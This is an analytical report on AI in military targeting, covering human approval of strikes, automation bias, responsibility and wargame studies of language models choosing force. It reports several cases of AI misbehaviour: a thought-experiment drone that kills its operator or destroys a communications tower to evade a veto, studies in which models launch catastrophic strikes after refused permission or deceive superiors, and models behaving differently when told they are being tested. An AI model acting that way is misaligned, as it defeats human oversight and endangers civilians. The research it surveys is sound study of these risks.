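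Such errors could be especially hard for a supervisor to catch. Suppose developers train a targeting model by rewarding it for every target a commander approves. The model might learn to describe doubtful vehicles in more confident language, because commanders approve confident descriptions more often. Its mistakes would then be concentrated among the proposals that looked soundest. Errors from a generator that picked coordinates at random would be easier to catch, because it would often propose a lake or an empty field, which anyone with a map would reject.

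The targeting model is hypothetical, and no public evidence shows a weapon acting on a goal of its own. The documented cases come from tests and from agents working with software. Studies of models in simulated crises are separate evidence, and they don't settle what models would do with real weapons either.

### Counting wrongful strikes

A simple formula shows how these considerations fit together:

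$$H = N \times e \times m \times h$$

$H$ is the expected wrongful harm and $N$ is the number of actions the system proposes. The error rate $e$ is the share of those actions that are wrong, $m$ is the share of errors the human check misses, and $h$ is the average harm per error that gets through. With no human check, $m$ is 1.

The following numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real weapon. Each row assumes 1,000 proposed strikes and the same harm per error.

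| Error rate | Human check | Wrongful strikes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | Catches 90 per cent of errors | 5 |
| 1 per cent | None | 10 |
| 0.1 per cent | None | 1 |
| 0.1 per cent | Catches 90 per cent of errors | 0.1 |

Over 1,000 decisions, a model with a 5 per cent error rate would make 50 mistakes, and a human check that stopped 45 of them would let five wrongful strikes through. A model with a 1 per cent error rate and no check would make only 10 mistakes, but all 10 would become wrongful strikes, twice as many as with the checked model. The two would be equal if the unchecked model had an error rate of 0.5 per cent, which is 5 per cent multiplied by the tenth of errors that the check misses. At 0.1 per cent, the unchecked model would make one wrongful strike, fewer than the checked model's five.

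The result depends on how many errors the check catches. If it caught only half, the weaker model would make 25 wrongful strikes, and even the unchecked model with a 1 per cent error rate would be safer. People who review machine proposals don't always catch many errors. The last row also matters because an army can keep the check when it adopts a better model, though it may still want to remove it for speed.

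In practice the four quantities affect one another. If commanders trust the model with the 0.1 per cent error rate enough to use it for 10,000 strikes instead of 1,000, then without a check it makes 10 wrongful strikes, as many as the model with ten times the error rate makes in 1,000. More convincing proposals can raise the share of errors that the check misses. And if an army moves the system from small drones to large missiles because of good results, each error does more harm. The formula also leaves out the benefit of correct strikes and the harm of refusing them.

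The strong version of the argument fails because sophistication affects every factor in the product, including the error rate. The weak version holds, since even a crude system, such as the random number generator, can cause terrible harm if it has enough weapons and nobody checks it. A buyer can therefore learn very little about a model's danger from its sophistication alone. A brilliant model causes almost no harm per error if it isn't connected to anything that can hurt people, unless it finds a way to connect itself.

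Anyone who proposes to drop the human check because the model is so good would have to show that its error rate really is low enough. Showing this takes a lot of testing. If a system makes no mistakes in $n$ independent tests, its true error rate is below $e$ with 95 per cent confidence once

$$(1-e)^n \leq 0.05$$

Showing that the error rate is below 0.5 per cent, the break-even point in the example, takes about 600 tests in a row without a mistake. Showing that it is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000. The test conditions would also have to resemble those in which the army meant to use the weapon. Waymo's hundreds of millions of miles on city streets did not prepare its cars for every construction zone on a freeway.

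## What human approval of a strike does, and when it fails

The formula for expected wrongful harm represents the human check only by the share of errors it misses. But a commander asked to approve a drone strike on a truck does more than catch errors. Even if it is the right truck, the commander must decide whether the attack is lawful and morally acceptable. The law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and sensors can't measure whether harm is excessive. If the strike goes wrong, investigators can ask the commander to explain it. Approval also takes time, which can slow an escalation between two armed states, and the commander can refuse, even for a reason the rules don't cover.

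Davidovic lists several purposes behind calls for human judgment: safety, attributing responsibility, human dignity and institutional stability. A human check can serve one of these purposes without serving another. For example, an officer who signs every strike request without reading it catches no errors, but investigators can still identify who approved the strike.

### A false alarm in 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. If the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had passed on the alarm as genuine, Soviet leaders would have had only minutes to decide whether to fire back. Petrov reported a malfunction, and he was right. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the satellite's sensors.

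Petrov refused to treat the computer's output as fact. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, he knew the system was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He later said he had not been certain. He had no power to launch missiles himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the alarm, so nobody can show that he prevented a war.

His reasoning depended on knowing how much an alarm was worth. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given night is 1 in 100,000, the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 1,000, and the system never misses a real attack. The probability that an alarm is genuine is then

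$$\frac{0.00001}{0.00001+0.001}\approx 0.01$$

or about 1 per cent. These numbers are invented, and in the tense autumn of 1983 an attack may have seemed much likelier. But an officer who has no idea how often the system raises false alarms can't make even a rough estimate of this kind.

Human approval is a real check only if the person has enough time to look, information that doesn't come from the system under review, an understanding of how that system can fail, and the authority to say no. Petrov had little time, but he had the other three to some degree.

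### The Vincennes and the Patriots

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the plane correctly as it climbed, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them and identified it as an Iranian F-14 fighter.

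The US Navy's inquiry found that the captain, Will Rogers, had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. He had full authority to refuse. But the reports from his own crew, the independent information he needed, were wrong, and he was also directing a surface battle. Nobody involved had any AI to rely on. Later investigations blamed human error by overwhelmed personnel (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

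The opposite mistake killed three airmen in 2003. The Patriot, an American missile system, can classify an incoming object and recommend firing at it, or fire automatically. On 23 March, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery classified a returning British Tornado jet as an anti-radar missile, and its crew fired, killing both men in the jet. Ten days later another Patriot killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

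The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that the US Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had no link to headquarters, which had a wider picture of the air traffic. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also criticised Patriot's largely automatic operation and the trust in its software that training had encouraged.

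The crew of the Vincennes shot down an airliner after disregarding correct data from the ship's Aegis system, which showed the plane climbing. The Patriot crew shot down a Tornado jet after accepting their system's wrong classification of it. Advice to trust computers less might have saved the Tornado but would not have helped the airliner. Both crews needed a quick way to check what they believed against another source.

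### Twenty seconds a name

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call on Lavender, an Israeli system that used machine learning to rate how likely people in Gaza were to be militants. There is no public evidence that it relied on a language model. According to six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, it marked up to 37,000 people early in the war, and the army knew from a sample that about 10 per cent of its identifications were wrong. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving a bombing. Several said the main check was to make sure the target was a man.

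The Israeli army denied this account. It said it used no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without the records of individual strikes.

If the officers were right, reviewers had too little time to check much. At 20 seconds per name, ten officers working ten-hour days could review 37,000 names in just over two days. At half an hour per name, they would need 185 days. In 20 seconds, a reviewer can notice a woman's name on a list of men but can't find out whether a phone has changed hands or two people share a name. A system that rates people by their data is likely to make errors in such cases.

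### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, reports more than 150 people killed, including at least 123 children. O'Connor reports 156 dead, including 120 children, and Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults. The Straits Times, in *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, reports that the strike killed more children than any other American targeting error this century.

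The Pentagon had still not released its investigation by 26 November. The public knows its findings mainly through officials who told Bloomberg about flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery and over-reliance on AI. They said some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had relied too heavily on Maven, the targeting software that includes Claude. Some users expected Maven to flag old records or contradictions in the intelligence on possible targets, though Torpey notes that it is not clear why.

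The site had once been part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By 2017, walls and separate entrances had cut it off from the base, and a 2018 satellite image showed a football pitch and playground markings. *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that an American analyst noted the changes in 2019, but in a tool that had no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several more times in later years but never corrected the record. When they entered the site into Maven with other candidates, Maven recommended it as a target for the first day.

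The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps, so independent information was easy to find. But officials told Bloomberg that the pace of the strikes had reduced the time available for further confirmation. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. This average isn't the time anyone spent on each target, because many people worked in parallel and had prepared some of the targets earlier.

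The specialists most likely to object were mostly gone. Teams working to reduce civilian harm had shrunk by roughly 90 per cent across the department, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. No one from these teams reviewed the site before the launch. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites a CNN report that the Pentagon's target-development platform had also displayed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency".

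Former military officials told Semafor in March that people, not AI, were to blame for the strike on a school in Iran. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite images with old ones. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times reprint, reports that officials thought at the time that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

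The later finding is compatible with much of this. People created the false record and failed to correct it, and Maven passed it on. But if staff thought the software would catch old records, they had a reason to check less carefully, so the software could weaken the check even while it worked as designed. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. The finding also doesn't single out Claude. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) describes Claude as ranking targets and drafting legal justifications for strikes, while Oman Observer writes that it identifies points of interest and doesn't directly create targets.

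A second reviewer adds little when both the system and the reviewer rely on the same faulty record. Let $s$ be the share of the system's errors that come from such shared data, and suppose the reviewer misses all of these. If the reviewer misses a share $m_0$ of the other errors, the overall share missed is

$$m = s + (1-s)\,m_0$$

If half the errors come from shared data, and the reviewer misses all of those but catches 90 per cent of the rest, the check misses 55 per cent of all errors. In the earlier example of a model that made 50 mistakes in 1,000 proposals, 27 or 28 of them would become wrongful strikes, not five. Asking the reviewer to concentrate harder can't bring the share of missed errors below 50 per cent, but having the reviewer look up the address on a public map might.

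Some proposed fixes supply that kind of outside information. After the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the features had already caught some anomalies. Targeting experts have suggested automatically checking targets against sites such as Google Maps. Although software can weaken the human check, it can also strengthen it if staff know what the software examines and someone follows up on its warnings.

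In one case from the same war, a human check worked. NDTV's *How An AI-Generated Intelligence Report Almost Triggered US-China War* (2026) describes how an analyst with a US special operations command used a chatbot to review intelligence on a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot misidentified the cargo, and the resulting report wrongly described it as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials examined the underlying intelligence, found the error and called off the operation.

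Those officials had time to check the report because ships are slow, and they checked it against evidence the chatbot had not written. Rereading the report, however carefully, would not have exposed its false statement. It was still a close call, because the check came after the aircraft had taken off.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. It can lead people to follow bad advice, as the Patriot crew did, or to overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm, as some of the Maven users may have done.

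In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students perform a simulated flying task. Students without an automated aid responded correctly to 97 per cent of the events that mattered, compared with 59 per cent among students whose aid failed to point out the same events. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though other instruments, which they knew to be reliable, showed that it was wrong.

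In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, gave some of them advice from a human analyst or an AI system, and let them change their answers. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust its advice slightly. Those with a little more knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among people who knew the most. The answers also depended on how difficult the task was and how competent the adviser was said to be.

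This suggests that a short introduction to AI could make an officer more willing to defer to it. But the participants were members of the public who faced no real danger. The study also compared people who already differed in experience, so it doesn't show that training a particular officer would change how much that officer defers to AI.

People can give so much weight to a robot's random advice that they become less accurate in simulated decisions to kill. In two experiments, Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) briefly showed more than 500 people images of targets and asked whether to fire a drone's missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people changed their minds in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent. The images were deliberately hard to judge, so people had some reason to want a second opinion.

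Experiments with language models show similar effects outside the military. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied 758 management consultants, some working with GPT-4 and some without AI. On a business problem they chose because GPT-4 would probably get it wrong, about 84 per cent of consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with 60 to 70 per cent of those using GPT-4. On tasks GPT-4 could do well, it helped consultants considerably.

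In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the others, even though they could ignore the advice and knew that language models make mistakes. The trial was small, but it suggests that general training doesn't fully prevent people from accepting a model's errors.

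None of these studies gives a value for $m$ that an army could use. Most of the advisers were wrong far more often than a targeting system an army would want to buy. Rarer errors might do less total harm but be harder to catch, because a commander who has seen 500 good recommendations has less reason to open the file on the next one. The experiments still make it unsafe to assume that a person who could catch an error will do so.

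### The decision before the approval

Davidovic argues that even an attentive commander may have little left to decide. In Davidovic's view, the four features that make LLM agents useful for combining battlefield data and managing operations also transfer important judgments from people to the agent.

An agent with initiative can send another drone or consult another sensor without asking, and it can decide when it has enough evidence. Davidovic imagines an agent that remembers how tree shade once changed a vehicle's apparent colour and so accepts a lower level of confidence in a match. Older software asks a person for help at thresholds that engineers set in advance. An LLM agent may decide for itself when to ask, and even if a written rule tells it to ask, the model has to interpret that rule.

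A language-model agent can interpret and combine sources that share no common format. Drone footage may show four vehicles while a patrol reports "a small convoy" and an intercepted fuel request implies a different number. The agent may treat the disagreement as a clue instead of averaging the counts. This can be an advantage over older software, but the commander then receives a conclusion whose reasoning is hard to reconstruct.

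A goal-directed agent turns a broad order into smaller ones. If it is told to "maintain air superiority over sector 7", it might set its own tasks for surveillance, threat identification and interception, and reorder them when a new radar track appears. Each change may be sensible, but the agent has restated the commander's intent in its own terms.

An agent's memory of earlier events can affect its later recommendations. An agent that rated an area safe six hours ago might raise its threat rating after new radar data, because its memory includes a similar pattern that came before an ambush in an earlier battle. Two situations that look identical to the commander can therefore lead to different recommendations. A commander who disagrees with one cannot easily tell whether the agent has made a mistake or used something relevant from its memory.

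In Davidovic's terms, "normative and epistemic authority" moves to the agent, meaning the power to make morally and legally important choices and the responsibility for forming the beliefs behind them. Human judgment should at least be part of what explains and justifies a strike. If an army hit one truck and not another mainly because of what an agent included in its summary, the commander's approval explains very little. Davidovic concludes that such agents are incompatible with the "context-appropriate human judgment and control" that countries have been discussing at the United Nations.

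Davidovic accepts that people needn't decide every step, but argues that the judgment they exercise when designing and testing an agent can become too remote from the result to serve its purposes. Developers can't foresee every sub-goal the agent will create or how its memories will change the plan, so their intentions may not explain a particular strike.

Critics could also propose that supervisors watch the agent as it works. Davidovic takes this seriously because real oversight would satisfy at least some of the people who insist on human judgment. But the agent makes too many choices too quickly for a person to follow, so another AI agent would have to monitor it. The supervisor would then judge whether the monitor works properly rather than whether the truck is a lawful target. Davidovic leaves open whether that would be enough.

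Davidovic uses the example of a prosecutor who never saw an alibi to answer the objection that a human still makes the final decision. In that example, the police officer's choice of evidence explains the result.

Commanders have always relied on staff to select information for them, though, and the captain of the Vincennes decided on the basis of other people's reports. If the final decision involves no judgment when someone else selects the information, then much of human command already lacked judgment. Davidovic could answer that human analysts also exercise judgment, so an army that relies on them keeps human judgment in the chain even when the commander contributes little. That answer works for concerns about responsibility and dignity, but it is weaker for safety, because a careless analyst and a mistaken agent can leave the same fact out of a report.

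The Minab strike supports part of the argument, because much of what led to it happened long before anyone approved it. But the decisive errors involved an old record and an unread remark, both of which people had produced, so the case doesn't show what happens when an LLM agent selects the evidence.

The claim that people can't oversee such agents directly is also too strong if it covers every kind of oversight. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals with an error rate of 5 per cent, and staff rebuild 50 of them at random from the original evidence. If they recognise every mistake they see, the chance that they find at least one is

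$$1-0.95^{50}\approx 0.92$$

People who review only a sample of the strikes would probably learn that the agent was making mistakes, but most of the wrong strikes would still go ahead unless the review took place before the strikes and the commander halted the rest. Sampling is therefore a way to test the agent, but it doesn't replace a human decision about each target.

Davidovic believes these uses can't be justified for the foreseeable future, but rejects a ban as unrealistic. Armed forces already use some of these systems, other industries use similar agents, and governments are paying for more. Davidovic instead recommends new ways to test agents together with the people who use them, and software safeguards that don't rely on a language model to interpret them. One example would be a fixed rule that blocks strikes on listed schools, though it wouldn't protect a school missing from the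 list.

Davidovic also wants limits on how far human judgment may be from the result, and a clearer account of why people want that judgment involved. Where a person can't substantially affect the outcome, Davidovic argues, insisting on a final signature is "little more than window-dressing" and may distract from measures that would help. Davidovic doesn't apply this to every weapon, since a person can still reduce the risks of object-recognition software, for instance by looking at the same image.

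### Who answers for a mistake

Human approval of a strike might still matter if it made someone responsible. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. He asked who would be responsible when a highly autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it.

It is hard to blame the programmer for a strike if the army knew about the weapon's limitations, or if the weapon learned to make choices its designers couldn't predict. The commander sent the weapon into battle but didn't choose the target, and Sparrow thought it unfair to punish someone for a decision they couldn't control. Blaming the machine makes no sense unless it can be punished, which seems to require that it can suffer. Sparrow concluded that this lack of anyone to hold responsible, known as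 the responsibility gap, would make using such weapons unethical.

Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens argued in 2015 that a sufficiently senior person could close the responsibility gap by accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon did. A general who agreed freely and understood the risk fully could hardly call the blame unfair afterwards. Investigators would then know whom to hold responsible, but it is less clear whether that person would be guilty, since agreeing to accept punishment doesn't turn an unforeseeable accident into a crime.

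In *Just war and robots' killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compared weapons with other engineered products, such as bridges. Society decides how reliable a bridge must be, and a builder who ignores that standard is to blame if the bridge fails as a result. If the bridge met the standard but failed in a very unlikely way, perhaps nobody is to blame, and that alone doesn't make it wrong to build bridges. Similarly, people can be responsible for setting a weapon's acceptable error rate, testing it and using it only in suitable conditions.

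This reply is strong where tests have established the error rate, but much weaker for an agent whose behaviour changes with its memory, or for a weapon used in places unlike the test range. People under attack also have no say in the standard, unlike the people under the bridge.

Human approval can also put too much blame on the person who gives it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people blame a human operator who had little control over an automated system. The operator absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash. An officer who had 20 seconds and a single screen to review a strike could take the blame for it, while the people who designed the screen and set the quota faced few questions.

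Human approval of a strike also doesn't guarantee that anyone will take responsibility for it. The Los Angeles Times notes that American doctrine makes commanders responsible for the decision to strike a target, and Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said that people kept the final authority over strikes in Iran. Yet nine months after the Minab strike, the United States hadn't publicly accepted responsibility. A US official told CNN that the review needed more time partly because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps (Cohen, 2026, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). Responsibility was spread across so many people that it was hard to assign, even though no autonomous weapon was involved.

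United Nations investigators focused on the duty to check targets. They found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. In their view, it had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military objective, and this "went beyond mere negligence". An army still has this duty when it has made checking difficult for itself.

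### Taking the person away

An army that removed a careful check would lose its chance to catch errors before a strike and to weigh the harm to particular civilians. If the check was a 20-second formality, removing it might hardly change the number of mistakes, because reviewers had lost the ability to catch most of them when commanders raised the pace or cut the staff. This is as much a reason to repair the check as to abolish it.

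Even a nominal human check limits how quickly strikes can be made. An officer who takes 20 seconds per target can approve at most 180 an hour. Software that needs no approval doesn't have this limit, so the number of strikes, and therefore of mistakes, could rise sharply. During a crisis between nuclear powers, the loss of time could matter more than the loss of accuracy, because the other side would also have less time to work out whether an attack was deliberate.

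Neither human approval nor AI assistance guarantees fewer deaths. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) finds no evidence that Maven's AI targeting reduced harm or made strikes more accurate. A rise in deaths after an army adopts AI doesn't prove that the software caused it, because the wars and the pace of bombing change too. Somebody has to examine the strikes afterwards to separate these causes.

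Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a person or a machine decides. After Minab, the military quickly completed the first two stages of its damage assessment. By early July, while strikes on Iran continued, commanders had still not ordered the usual third stage, a full review of imagery and other intelligence, according to Cohen's sources. A US official said the separate investigation was meant to replace that review. Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the interviews with those involved had revealed.

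A review after a strike can improve later decisions but can't stop that strike. Refusals like Petrov's are too rare to show up in an average error rate, and a test range would probably never produce a situation that calls for one. If no person has to approve the strike, the weapon can hold fire only for reasons that somebody anticipated or that the software has learned to recognise. If a person does have to approve it but sees only a recommendation and a countdown, they can still refuse, but they would have little more than a hunch to go on.

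## How language models behave when they decide about force

In June 2023 news outlets reported that a US Air Force drone had attacked its operator in a simulation. The story came from a talk by Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in Britain. Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator* quotes Hamilton as saying that the drone killed the operator for keeping it from its objective and, after its trainers took away points for that, destroyed the communication tower the operator used to hold it back.

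No such test took place. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* traces the claim to the society's conference report. The society added a correction on 2 June saying that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. An Air Force spokesperson quoted by Task & Purpose (2023) also denied that the service had run any such simulation. Hamilton still called the outcome plausible in a statement that Vice published.

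The story does illustrate how a goal can conflict with a veto. Suppose a drone earns 10 points for each target it destroys. It finds ten targets and the operator forbids three, so it scores 70. If it killed the operator, it would score 100. A penalty of 50 points for killing the operator reduces that to 50, so the drone does better by obeying. But destroying the communications tower carries no penalty, so the drone could still score 100 that way.

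Destroying the tower helps the drone gain points only when a human is on the loop, because the operator's silence then counts as permission. With a human in the loop, cutting the link would leave the drone with no points, though it could still gain some by misleading the operator into approving.

Unlike the imaginary drone, which learned from points, a language model usually receives its goal in words. Researchers have to test whether it treats a human's refusal as an obstacle to that goal.

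### Early wargames and refused permission

In 2023 the US military reportedly began evaluating five language models in a simulated conflict, according to Stanford HAI (2024), Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues at Stanford and the Georgia Institute of Technology, describes wargames in which a single model played eight invented countries. The countries could negotiate trade deals, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, and another model described the consequences after each turn. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, and ran ten games with each model from each of three starting points: a calm world, an invasion and a cyberattack.

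The Decoder's *AI agents can increase military escalation and nuclear risks, study says* describes a scoring system that researchers developed to measure escalation. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) report in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that all five models escalated at first. Peaceful actions were more common than violent ones, but some of the escalation was sudden and hard to predict, and most of the models chose violent or nuclear actions in rare cases. The models are long out of date, and no people played the same game for comparison.

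*Nuclear Deployed* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the drone story because it tested what a model does when a superior says no. The study ran 14,400 simulations with 12 later models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5. A model acted as an agent in a crisis where a catastrophic action, such as a nuclear strike, might seem to serve its task. Most of the models took such an action in 13 to 99 per cent of runs without being told to. Some did so after a superior had refused permission, and some used deception. Models with stronger reasoning were often more likely to cause a catastrophe.

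The researchers designed these scenarios to make being helpful conflict with being harmless, so the percentages don't estimate how often a model would disobey in ordinary use. But the result is a warning against relying on a veto when an instruction not to fire is the only safeguard, because the model may not follow it.

### Hospitals and railway stations

The law of war requires armies to distinguish civilian objects from military ones and forbids attacks on civilian objects. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, October 2025) tested whether GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 follow this rule. Drinkall adapted the wargame by Rivera and colleagues to an air conflict among six unnamed countries, all played by the same model. On each of 14 turns, a country chose three actions from a list of 30. Fifteen of the actions were strikes, five on military targets, five on "dual-use"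 targets such as railway stations and power plants, and five on civilian sites such as hospitals and refugee camps.

Each model played 30 games, ten in each of three regions. Llama 3.1 struck at least one civilian site in about two thirds of its games, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini 2.5 in about a sixth. The region made little difference.

In those rates, a single strike on a civilian site makes the whole game a breach. Each game has 252 actions, since six countries each take three actions on each of 14 turns. Llama 3.1 averaged about 3.5 strikes on civilian sites per game, or 1.4 per cent of the actions, whereas choosing at random would have produced 42. The models mostly avoided civilian sites but didn't do so reliably, even though the list of actions named each target plainly.

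Drinkall also estimated the civilian deaths from each strike on a dual-use or civilian target, based on three historical attacks of the same kind. The average estimate rose from 16.5 deaths per strike in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. These estimates are too rough to predict real deaths, but the rise suggests that testing a single decision could miss what happens later in a conflict. Drinkall acknowledges that giving the models a list in which half the options were strikes may have encouraged aggression. The study also had no human baseline, so it can't show whether officers given the same list would have done better.

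### Nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead opposing, invented nuclear powers in 21 two-player games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The software occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to simulate an accident.

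In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons or went further. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 twice chose a lesser nuclear option that an accident then escalated to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options for concession or surrender, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2 behaved differently when a game had a deadline. In games without one, it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost all four of its matches against the other models. In games with a deadline, it crossed the tactical nuclear threshold every time and won six of eight. The deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so Payne couldn't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenarios' other details.

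The rules also rewarded escalation, because territory moved towards whichever side had escalated further and a large enough lead won the game. GPT-5.2 therefore lost territory when it showed restraint, whatever its opponent was thinking. Payne had given the models characters to play, one a leader anxious not to look weak and the other known for bravado. With only 21 games, the differences between the models are uncertain.

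*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) reduced the crisis to one move. Each of nine models advised the only country with nuclear weapons in the last round of a board game. The enemy couldn't retaliate, and a launch guaranteed victory. Touchent told each model that its leaders expected it to win and didn't mention civilians. He varied how well the country was doing and wrote the prompt in four languages, running each combination 30 times.

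The results were most informative when the country was about to win anyway. In English, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs, and GPT-5.2 and three other models launched every time. In Japanese, Claude Sonnet never launched. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs whatever the language or the state of the game.

The largest of these studies found much more cautious behaviour. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts and varied which country the model was advising. They ran every prompt five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios a model could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 per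 cent of its answers. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, which makes it possible to compare the set-ups.

| Study | GPT-5.2's task | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Lead a country through a long crisis | At least tactical use in 64 per cent of games |
| Touchent | Make the last move in a board game and win | 93 to 100 per cent of runs |
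| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five options to a real country | Under 2 per cent of answers |

The first figure covers whole games with many decisions and the others cover single decisions, so they aren't strictly comparable. Still, the same model went from almost never recommending a nuclear strike to almost always launching one, depending on who wrote the game. Calling a model "escalatory" or "restrained" therefore means little without describing the prompt and the rules.

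### Why the answers change

Telling a language model that it is being tested for alignment can make it less willing to start a war. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) asked 20 models, including the recent GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to act as a leader deciding whether to launch a full-scale war. The models received a forecast that rated five factors as low or high: the chance of success, public support at home, civilian casualties, military casualties and economic cost. Each model rated its willingness from 0 to 100 ten times for each of the 32 combinations, with and without the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values".

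Across the 12,800 answers, average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3 with the sentence added, and it fell for all 20 models. The chance of success had been the most influential factor for 17 of them, but with the sentence, civilian casualties became the most influential for 12. This happened mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support. The evidence that they gave more weight to civilian casualties was weak.

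Patterns in the training text are another likely cause. When Touchent told Claude Sonnet to reason in Japanese instead of English, launches fell from 93 to 37 per cent. The prompt stayed in English, so a faulty translation can't explain the drop. The Japanese reasoning also mentioned moral costs and lost lives more often, and Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on their victims. Jensen and colleagues found that models' answers also reflected real-world text about the country they were advising. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of crisis answers when advising North Korea and in 10 per cent when advising the United States. In a sample that the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers for China cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

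This evidence is indirect, since the researchers couldn't inspect the models' training data. It also doesn't explain why several models launched almost as readily in Japanese as in English, even though their training text presumably included Japanese.

Some of the behaviour looks like role-play. In one of Payne's games, Claude justified a nuclear threat by citing its "role as aggressor" and a warning in the scenario that the opportunity might not come again. But each model played both leaders over the tournament and kept much of its own style, so the assigned role explains only part of the behaviour.

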